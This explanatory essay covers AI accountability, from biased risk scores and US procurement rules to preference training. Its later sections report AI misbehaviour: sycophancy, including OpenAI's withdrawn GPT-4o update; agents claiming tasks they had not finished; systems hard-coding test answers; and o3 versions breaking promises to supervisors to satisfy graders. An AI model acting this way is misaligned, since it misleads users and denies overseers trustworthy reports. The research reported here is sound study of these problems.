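A court could reduce group A's false-alarm rate to group B's by randomly ignoring about 62% of group A's high-risk labels. It would then treat as low risk about 246 more people whom the police will rearrest, and it would treat people with the same label differently depending on their group. Some people would accept both consequences to spare the innocent members of group A, and others would not, even if they all agreed on every prediction.

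Susienka reports the same pattern in the COMPAS risk tool, which produced more false alarms for Black defendants and more misses for white ones. Susienka attributes the disparity to data that acts as a proxy for race, and says the predictions were not especially accurate. Both criticisms may be right, but the pattern appears in the example above without any proxy for race, so removing the proxies or improving the tool's accuracy might leave some of the disparity in place. Equivant, which owns COMPAS, rejects many of the criticisms, and Susienka notes that much seems to depend on which conception of fairness people apply.

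The base rates may need questioning, because an arrest depends on what the police did as well as what the suspect did. A group that the police watch more closely may therefore have a higher rearrest rate for the same behaviour. More data would not necessarily correct this. As Susienka notes, the more widespread an injustice is, the more likely a system is to learn the pattern from its training data.

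### Grok and its owner's opinions

When Musk launched Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that xAI's ultimate goal was a "maximally truth-seeking AI" (Zeff, *Grok 4 seems to consult Elon Musk to answer controversial questions*, 2025). Within days, users noticed that Grok was looking up Musk's opinions. *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (MacRumors, 2025) reports that when the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations in its answer concerned Musk's views.

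The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes testing the chatbot by asking which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and requesting a one-word answer. On the first attempt, Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Hamas" or "Gaza".

xAI had not told Grok to do this. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the company explained that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. Knowing that xAI had built it, it then searched for what the company or Musk had said, so as to align itself with them. xAI changed Grok's instructions and published the changes. It also said that the behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the model itself, according to The Decoder (2025).

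Willison called his own prompt an "obvious gotcha", and a one-word answer about which side to support can't be checked against the facts. The episode is therefore poor evidence about Grok's accuracy on factual questions. But it does show that an aim of seeking the truth gives little guidance when a question has no factual answer. Grok based its reply on its owner's opinions instead.

The correction also depended on people outside the company. Howard and Willison could see Grok's searches, test the behaviour and publish what they found, and xAI had a reputation to protect. By contrast, an applicant turned down by a bank usually can't see the system's reasoning or anyone else's results.

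### Truth-seeking by government order

In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for large language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), quoted in Harper (2026), *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

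The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules that December. The memo, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats both principles but leaves out the reference to DEI. Agencies must ask vendors for their acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They can also ask for more, such as the model's standing instructions and bias test results. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

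The memo doesn't define truth or set a score that a model must reach. It relies largely on documents and tests that vendors supply, and advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's parameters. An agency can therefore learn a lot about how a developer tried to make a model accurate, but will often have to trust the developer's account of how accurate it is.

Agencies have since applied the policy in different ways. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter to its purchasing staff in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, drafted a contract clause. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reported that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the draft, and that the "unbiased AI principles" were among the disputed terms.

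The agency released a revised clause around the start of October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the revision mostly drops the phrase, along with a ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually and report within seven days any material change that makes its outputs significantly less truthful. The government may run its own tests for truthfulness, bias and "other factors determined by the Government", and suspend use of the model at any time. The Pentagon has kept closer to the original wording. According to Harper, its memo of October 20, 2026 calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and gives purchasing staff template contract language.

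These rules contain most of what accountability requires, with the agency as the forum and termination or suspension as the sanction. But they make the vendor accountable to its customer, which Waldron calls agent-accountability. The budget office's memo tells agencies to let their own users report untruthful outputs. It creates no such channel for a benefit claimant whose file a model has summarised wrongly, and who may never learn that the agency used a model. The memo also places accountability on people rather than on the model, saying that following federal AI policy will "ensure that humans are accountable for agency actions and decisions involving LLMs".

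A customer can reasonably specify what it wants to buy, but applying a standard of truth to everyone is more contentious, as a dispute over Colorado's AI Act shows. The act required developers and deployers to guard against discrimination by AI systems, including in some employment decisions. xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that the law would force it to change what Grok says to fit the state's view of fairness. The Justice Department intervened, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

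In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which it would pursue companies that steer a system's outputs towards undisclosed aims instead of what users ask for or reasonably expect (Arnold & Porter, 2026). The FTC also argued that federal law overrides conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, urged the commission to withdraw the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". Colorado has meanwhile replaced its law. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, although in October enforcement was on hold and xAI's lawsuit was continuing.

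In the example of the two groups of defendants, a law that made a developer report an 80% risk as 60% would require a falsehood. A law could instead limit what a court or an employer does with the accurate figure, without requiring anyone to misstate it. xAI's argument is therefore stronger for a chatbot's factual statements than for a system that screens job applicants, where the law regulates a decision.

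### When people dispute the standard

Lechterman argues that accountability cannot decide questions that the facts leave open, such as whether to save more lives or more years of life, or which of two patterns of error to accept. Accountability is mainly a way to check whether conduct complies with principles that people have already settled. Software engineers may be perfectly accountable to managers who want profit whatever the harm to society, and officials who faithfully carry out the orders of a genocidal regime are also accountable in many respects.

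Lechterman illustrates the difficulty with a credit-rating system whose designers want to widen access to credit, reduce arbitrary decisions by loan officers and cut defaults. The system may achieve all three and still treat some people unfairly. Whether it has done wrong depends partly on how much weight intentions, actions and results deserve, and moral theories disagree about that. When many standards compete, a company can choose the one that burdens it least. Lechterman suggests that people who demand accountability in such cases may really be asking for someone to settle which standard applies.

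Accounts are still useful in the meantime, because records and impact assessments can expose a problem before people agree on what to call it. People can also condemn a violation of basic human rights without a complete theory of justice. If a lender had to report its false alarms for each group, the public would at least have specific figures to argue about.

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a way to proceed when the disagreement persists. They were concerned with health care, where budgets force decision-makers to refuse some treatments that would help patients. Their approach, accountability for reasonableness, sets four conditions for a fair decision process. The decision-makers must rely on reasons that those affected can accept as relevant. They must publish both the decision and the reasons. People must be able to challenge the decision, and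 the decision-makers must be willing to revise it in light of new arguments or evidence. Someone must also enforce these first three conditions.

In the intensive-care unit, this approach would require the hospital to announce in advance whether it aims to save the most lives or the most years of life, and to explain why. The man's family could then make a factual argument, that the system underestimated his life expectancy, or a moral one, that counting years discriminates against the old. An appeal might come too late to get him the bed, so the hospital would also need to review its rule afterwards and be willing to change it for later patients. If the rule were hidden in the system's objective, his family would not know which argument to make.

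Health services have used the approach in rationing dialysis and organ transplants. Critics say that it does not distinguish clearly enough between relevant and irrelevant reasons, and that Daniels and Sabin do not explain how it makes health care fairer. The first complaint is serious for automated decisions, because a lender can describe almost any statistical pattern as relevant to risk. The plumber might reply that the behaviour of other self-employed people is no reason to refuse her. A fair process would require the bank to hear that argument, but would not determine who was right.

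Truth is most useful to an applicant when a bank has a fact wrong. Suppose the bank's form asked for monthly income, she entered what she earned in a quiet January, and the system multiplied it by twelve. Her tax return would show that the figure was wrong, whatever anyone thought about fairness or profit. This helps her as the weaker party because she can prove the error without relying on the bank's goodwill. But the bank could still go on using the wrong figure for years. To get it corrected, she would have to learn what income the bank had used, and then show her tax return to someone with the power to make the bank decide again.

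## What happens when a system is trained to please an audience?

The plumber's tax return can help her only if someone at the bank reads it with an open mind. An officer who expects to explain the decision to an ombudsman may check the figures more carefully, while one who expects to explain it to a manager who dislikes lending to the self-employed may look for new reasons to refuse her. Answering to an audience can improve a judgement or distort it, and psychologists have studied for decades when each happens. Their findings are relevant to language models because developers train many of these models on an audience's approval.

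### How people think when they expect to explain themselves

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments and found that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. Before they form an opinion, people must learn that they will have to explain themselves, and they must not know the audience's views. They must also believe that the audience cares about accuracy and about how they reached their judgement, rather than about a particular result. It also helps if the audience is well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

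Each condition rules out an easier response. People who know what the audience thinks can agree with it, people who have already taken a position can defend it, and people who think the audience has no business asking can stop trying or refuse to change their minds.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested the first two responses. They asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. They promised some participants complete confidentiality. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. The experimenters described that person as liberal or conservative, or gave no description. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and others did so afterwards.

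Coders then scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A participant who only condemned capital punishment as barbaric scored 1. One who felt that some crimes deserved death but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3. The table gives the average complexity scores and the average positions (7 is the most liberal).

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Position, thoughts first | Position, position first |
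|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People who wrote down their thoughts before stating a position thought in the most complex terms when they expected an audience whose views they didn't know. When they knew the audience's views, they shifted their positions towards them. People who had already stated a position hardly shifted. They thought in simpler terms than people who expected no audience, and focused on reasons why they were right.

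Only the participants who first wrote out their thoughts moved towards the audience's view, although the researchers had expected people to conform to avoid thinking. This suggests that these participants had tried to see the issue from the audience's side and partly adopted its view. A loan officer who has absorbed a manager's opinions in this way might sincerely believe they came from careful reflection.

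Complex thinking can still be inaccurate, and even the highest average was only about 2 out of 7. Other experiments measured accuracy or bias more directly. In several that Tetlock and colleagues cite, people who expected to justify their views were less overconfident and paid more attention to contrary evidence. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (2019), a review of 266 experiments, reports many desirable effects, a more hopeful picture than Tetlock's, but the benefits are not dependable. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that accountability did not significantly improve people's moral judgements, whether they were accountable for their reasoning or for the outcome.

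Professionals can also be swayed by an audience. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting among staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

Intelligence agencies face the same problem with analysts, who write for policymakers. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) warn that judging analysts by policymakers' satisfaction may encourage them to support policymakers' mistaken views. But if analysts are completely independent and answer only to each other, they may write only for each other. An agency could instead judge how rigorously analysts reason, but they might then put their effort into looking rigorous.

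Schools provide some evidence that judging the process can work. Gill, Lerner and Meosky (2016), in *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education*, describe a programme in Cincinnati in which teachers assessed how their colleagues taught. The assessed teachers became better at raising pupils' test scores, although the assessment did not use those scores.

### Choosing whom to answer to

Habryka argues in *Integrity and accountability are core parts of rationality* that if audiences shape beliefs, people with power should choose their audiences carefully. The argument draws on several years of working on the online forum LessWrong and in other positions of influence. Habryka once thought that a community should give power to whoever reasons best, but came to think that people are accurate mostly about subjects where their income and standing depend on being right. Power brings strong incentives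 that have little to do with accuracy, so very competent people who hold power may have less accurate beliefs than competent people who do not.

Habryka sees a trade-off in audience size. A very large audience can judge only by the simplest values its members share. If an organisation tries to answer to "the public", someone will misread its statements. It then says less, which leads to more misreadings, until a press office controls everything it says. A very small audience, or one that thinks just like the organisation, may not notice the organisation's mistakes. Habryka recommends a small group that examines the organisation closely and lets a wider public see how it does so, as auditors and charity boards are meant to do.

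One commenter on the post objected that this treats two kinds of people alike. Some people say what they expect to happen, and criticism helps them find errors. Others say whatever seems socially acceptable, and the commenter thought accountability would at best make them act consistently while someone was watching. Habryka replied that the difference is partly one of degree, because everyone's beliefs contain contradictions and most people are sometimes tempted to say what sounds good.

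Habryka's post draws on experience rather than data, but one of its warnings fits the 1989 experiment. Habryka writes that people who face punishment whenever they change their minds will cling to their principles even after the evidence has turned against them. A more serious problem than the lack of data is that Habryka's advice lets the powerful choose their own examiners. The plumber's bank could choose auditors who understand credit risk very well but never think to ask how the system treats irregular incomes.

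The critic's distinction is also useful for language models. A model that has learned the facts and a model that has learned what its raters believe will give different answers only where the raters are wrong, and in those cases the raters will prefer the model that matches their beliefs.

### How a model learns from preferences

Developers usually begin with a model trained to predict text, and often fine-tune it on examples of good answers. The next stage is commonly reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts what raters will choose. The developer then adjusts the original model to produce answers with higher scores. Some methods skip the reward model, and some use another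 AI system as the rater, but these also rely on comparisons between answers.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians developed for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability rises towards 100% as A's lead grows.

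Suppose the plumber asks a chatbot whether she can afford a second van. Answer A praises her ambition and tells her to go ahead. Answer B correctly warns that the payments would exceed her spare income in most months. The developer shows both answers to 100 raters, and 60 prefer A. The reward model fits these choices best when the formula gives 0.6, which requires A to score higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

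The last stage can turn this modest lead into near-certainty. Developers typically reward high scores but subtract a penalty when the model's behaviour drifts far from where it started. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is:

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

If the model initially gave each answer half the time, then after training with a penalty of β = 1 it gives the flattering answer 60% of the time, the same as the share of raters who liked it. This rises to 69% with β = 0.5 and 98% with β = 0.1, at which point the preference of the 40 raters who wanted the warning has almost no effect on what the plumber reads. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the general case and shows that training makes a model agree with users' mistakes more often when agreeing answers earn higher rewards on average than correcting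 ones.

The same procedure can also favour honesty. If the developer gave the raters the plumber's accounts and time to check them, perhaps only 30 of the 100 would choose A. With β = 0.1, the trained model would then flatter her about once in 4,800 answers. The formula is the same in both cases, so the result depends on who the raters are, what they know and what the developer asks them to judge.

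Tetlock and colleagues saw people conform when they knew their audience's views. Preference training creates a similar situation, because many thousands of comparisons reveal the audience's tastes in detail. The similarity is in the incentives and doesn't depend on the model feeling social pressure. Preference training also leaves out much of what makes accountability useful for people. Gill and colleagues list four things that make people feel accountable: another person's presence, knowing that others can trace an action to them, having to give reasons, and expecting an evaluation. They criticise high-stakes school testing for relying on evaluation while neglecting reasons. An ordinary preference rating does the same, because the rater marks a finished answer and does not ask the model to defend it.

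### Flattery in released models

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in five leading AI assistants and looked for a cause in the preference data. Whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater would choose. Raters and reward models also sometimes preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a correct one.

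On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use. Users soon posted examples of the model praising poor ideas and endorsing rash decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. In its first statement, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gave a fuller explanation. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thought that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

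By OpenAI's account, the update did well in automated evaluations, and users who tried it in a small-scale comparison seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and the company gave the users' ratings more weight than the testers' concerns. It later called this the wrong decision and said that it would treat such behavioural problems as reasons to block a release. Outsiders could not rerun the training to check how much each change contributed, but OpenAI's explanation fits the mechanism in the van example, with users as the raters.

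Larger studies suggest that the problem extends beyond one faulty update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers on questions about personal conduct. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, selecting cases in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

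The researchers then ran experiments with more than 2,400 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a model. After talking to a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer that trained a model on those ratings would therefore make the harm worse while its measure of quality improved.

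Training a model to sound warmer can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models to give warmer answers. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks such as answering factual and medical questions. The warmer models were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially when the user said they were sad.

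A model is sometimes right to give way to a user. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions and counted how often the models changed them. They classed 58% of cases as sycophantic, but in about 44% of all cases the model moved from a wrong answer to a right one, and in about 15% it moved from right to wrong. A model that never gave way would have kept many more errors. A model should give way only if the user's objection contains a good reason, but a rating of the final answer may not distinguish a model that weighed the reason from one that simply gave in.

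### Agents with several audiences

A chatbot usually has one user at a time, but an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using tools such as email and file storage, may receive messages from its owner, strangers and other agents. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with such agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and the open model Kimi K2.5, often trying to make them misbehave.

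Unlike Grok, which had searched for its owner's opinions, these agents did not reliably act as though they were accountable to their owners. They tended to satisfy whoever was addressing them most urgently, recently or forcefully, even against the owner's interests. Shapira and colleagues attribute this partly to the agents having no dependable representation of whom they serve, who else their actions might affect and what they owe to each. The model also receives both the owner's instructions and a stranger's message as text, so being told who the owner is does not let it verify that claim.

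Some agents also reported finishing tasks they had not finished. An owner who relies on such a report will not know there is anything to question.

The study was a search for weaknesses and did not measure how often they occur. The software was at an early stage, and some agents refused improper requests despite sustained pressure. But the study shows that an organisation cannot make an agent answerable to it merely by naming itself as the owner in the agent's instructions. If a bank let an agent handle applicants' messages, the most insistent applicant might get the best treatment, which would be unfair to the others and could not be detected from any single conversation.

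### When the affected people are the audience

A rater's click changes how a model behaves, but in Bovens's terms that is control rather than accountability. The rater cannot ask the developer why the model recommended the second van, and the developer owes no reply. An ombudsman can ask the bank which income figure it used, reject a vague answer and ask again. The ombudsman can also check the answer against the file, so the bank gains less from giving a pleasing one.

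The people who rate a system's answers often don't bear the consequences. Developers pay contractors to compare answers, and business customers judge whether a system meets their needs. Suppose the bank uses a language model to summarise loan applications and trains it on loan officers' ratings. If officers prefer summaries that confirm their first impressions, the model will learn to write them, and the plumber will never see the summary that counted against her. Training a system to make loan decisions that please applicants would hardly work either, because almost all of them want to be approved.

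Chatbot users come closer to being both the audience and the people affected, but a chatbot's answers can also affect people outside the conversation. When a model tells a user that he was right to stop speaking to his brother, the user can press the thumbs-up button, but the brother has no way to rate the answer.

Asking affected people can still produce information that nobody else has. Gill and colleagues note that American schools have traditionally made teachers answer very little to their students, but districts such as Pittsburgh have begun to include student surveys in teacher evaluations. In recent studies, survey results were modestly correlated with how much teachers raised student achievement. Students have good evidence about the teaching because they see every lesson, whereas a refused applicant sees only the refusal and any explanation that comes with it.

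Suppose the bank asks refused applicants to rate its explanations, and trains a model to write ones that rate well. In one version, the bank thanks the plumber for her application and says it considered her circumstances carefully. In another, it says the system took her income from a quiet January and multiplied it by twelve. Most applicants might find the first more considerate, and few could tell whether it was true. Only the second would show the plumber that she needed her tax return, and she would still need someone at the bank who had to reply when she sent it.

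## Does an objective or a written set of rules make a system accountable?

The bank could hold the system to a fixed objective, such as its average error on past loans, instead of relying on people's ratings. Raters may be tired or misinformed, but the average error comes from a formula, and anyone with the records can recalculate it. Developers can also write down how a model should behave, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Either approach gives critics a more definite standard to cite than raters' approval.

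### How an objective steers a system

Training repeatedly changes a system to improve its score on the objective. This looks a lot like accountability because the system is judged against a standard, falling short has a consequence, and the same formula applies to every case.

The scoring system lacks the conversation in Kun's cycle. Nobody asks why the plumber scored 0.80, and the formula has no place for the objection that repayment is the wrong thing to measure. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) shows how little information a reward carries. The paper models AI agents that a developer or customer keeps or drops depending on whether their actions earn rewards. It represents the whole selection process only by how often each action earns a reward in each situation. That frequency does not reveal who evaluates the agent or by what criteria, so a careful ombudsman and a program that only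 checks whether a task is finished could, in some situations, give identical rewards.

### The value choices in a cut-off

An objective or a cut-off also contains decisions about whose losses matter. The bank's break-even point is one case of a general rule. Let p be the probability that an applicant would repay, a the cost of approving someone who defaults, and r the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid. Lending has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, and refusing has an expected cost of p × r. Lending is the cheaper choice when:

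p > a / (a + r)

If the bank counts only its own money, a is £5,000 and r is £1,000, which gives the cut-off of about 0.83 that the plumber missed.

Suppose the calculation also includes the applicant's losses. A default costs the borrower £3,000 in fees and damaged credit, which raises a to £8,000. A tradesperson who is wrongly refused a van loses £7,000 of work, which raises r to £8,000 as well. The cut-off falls to 0.50. Lending to the plumber now has an expected cost of £1,600, compared with £6,400 for refusing her, so she gets the loan.

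The bank may reply that it is a business and has no duty to count her lost work. That is an argument about what lenders owe applicants, and the formula works equally well whether or not the bank counts that loss.

The same choice can be hidden inside the score. Suppose the software company trains the system on ten borrowers like the plumber, of whom eight repaid, but multiplies the error on each defaulter by five because bad loans cost five times as much as missed good ones. The score that minimises the total weighted error is then 8/(8 + 2 × 5), or 0.44, instead of 0.80. The bank can use a neutral-looking cut-off of 0.50 and still refuse the same people as before. The decision about costs has moved from the bank's policy to the software company's training code, and a clerk who reads "0.44" may take it for a fact about the applicant.

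### A health programme that predicted cost instead of need

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so many hospitals use commercial scoring tools to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools. Unusually for outside researchers, the team had access to the tool's inputs, scores and objective, and to the patients' later medical records.

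The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The tool did not use race as an input, but at the 3% cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

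This happened because the hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but the developer had trained the tool to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year. The tool predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination and distrust of the health system. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of cover does not explain the gap. An auditor who checked the tool only against its objective would have found almost nothing wrong.

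To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illness, which a tool has to predict, so the researchers also trained three tools in the same way but with different targets. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each tool scored highest.

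| Target in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made the tool worse at finding expensive patients. The researchers call cost a reasonable choice because the programme existed partly to save money. An insurer trying to control spending could defend the first row of the table, and a doctor could defend the third.

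Doctors who saw the scores corrected only a little of the disparity. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the target with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

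A better target may not remove every difference. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* used a different measure of how the two groups' data differ. When chronic conditions replaced cost as the target, the difference disappeared among high-risk patients, but differences remained among lower-risk patients.

### When a system gets too good at raising a proxy

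Cost is a plausible proxy for need because sicker patients generally receive more care, but it failed for people who needed care and did not get it. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding information, the usual remedy for a poor prediction, can make matters worse when the proxy is flawed.

The main example is a court tool that predicts arrests because nobody can observe all crimes. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence was more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood has little effect on how people behave, that person is also less likely to offend in future, but may still be more likely to be arrested. Adding neighbourhood to the tool therefore improves its predictions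 of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version for simple models. If, among people who are otherwise alike, a piece of information is correlated in opposite directions with the proxy and the real outcome, the developer should leave it out. Checking this requires some knowledge of the real outcome, which the developer usually lacks. The developer therefore has to make an assumption about how crime varies between neighbourhoods, and cannot confirm it by measuring how accurately the tool predicts arrests.

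A proxy can also become less reliable as a system gets better at raising it, a problem known as over-optimisation. Suppose a developer scores a coding agent by whether its program passes ten tests. A weak agent can pass more tests only by writing a better program, but a stronger one may store the ten expected answers and return them for those inputs. Its program then gets a perfect score but fails on any other input. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AI systems routinely do this kind of thing, including hard-coding answers to tests, training on test data and playing down problems in their work.

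Something similar can happen in lending. If the software company judges its system by the share of borrowers who keep up their payments for a year, the system may come to favour borrowers who start missing payments soon after the year ends. Its score would improve while the bank's losses grew.

### Models that follow the grader

A developer who reads the agent's code can see the ten stored answers, but the problem is harder to spot when a model has learned to work out what its grader rewards. A grader is the person, program or model that scores a system's outputs during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader internally and acts on what it expects the grader to reward. In one of the paper's tests, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random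 odd number. Stray text alongside the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Reward-seeking is difficult to measure because a model that serves the grader and one that serves the user behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore made the grader's and user's preferences conflict. They took versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and fine-tuned the copies on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded one programming style and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed.

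The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and compared how often each used a given style. If the style changed to match whatever the documents said graders liked, the model was following the grader's preferences over the users'. Teaching the model only about the grader would not have been enough, because it might have assumed that users wanted the same style and adopted it to please them.

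Across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The researchers also tested conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, and those results changed comparatively little during training. The model had become more responsive to graders, rather than to authority in general.

In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. An early version of o3 broke its promise 40% of the time in the first case and 24% in the second. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a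 shorter account of the study, describes the same pattern in a test where the model came under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

Two results support the method. The researchers trained three other models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each had learned to please. A model trained to cheat on tests also sided with the grader far more than the original model did, and the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points. But the results cover a narrow set of tasks, mostly in programming, and come from versions of o3 that had not been through safety training, so they do not establish how the released model behaved.

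Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL*, a post that uses a toy mathematical model to explore how training produces such traits, hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

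As a simplified example, suppose a model starts out 1,000 times more likely to use a trick that suits one kind of task than to think about its grader, and each round of training doubles the odds of any approach that works in that round. After 20 rounds on one kind of task, the odds of both approaches have doubled 20 times, so the trick is still 1,000 times more likely. If the developer instead spreads the 20 rounds over ten kinds of task, each trick works in only two rounds, while thinking about the grader works in all 20. Its odds relative to each trick grow by a factor of 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, which makes it roughly 262 times more likely than each trick.

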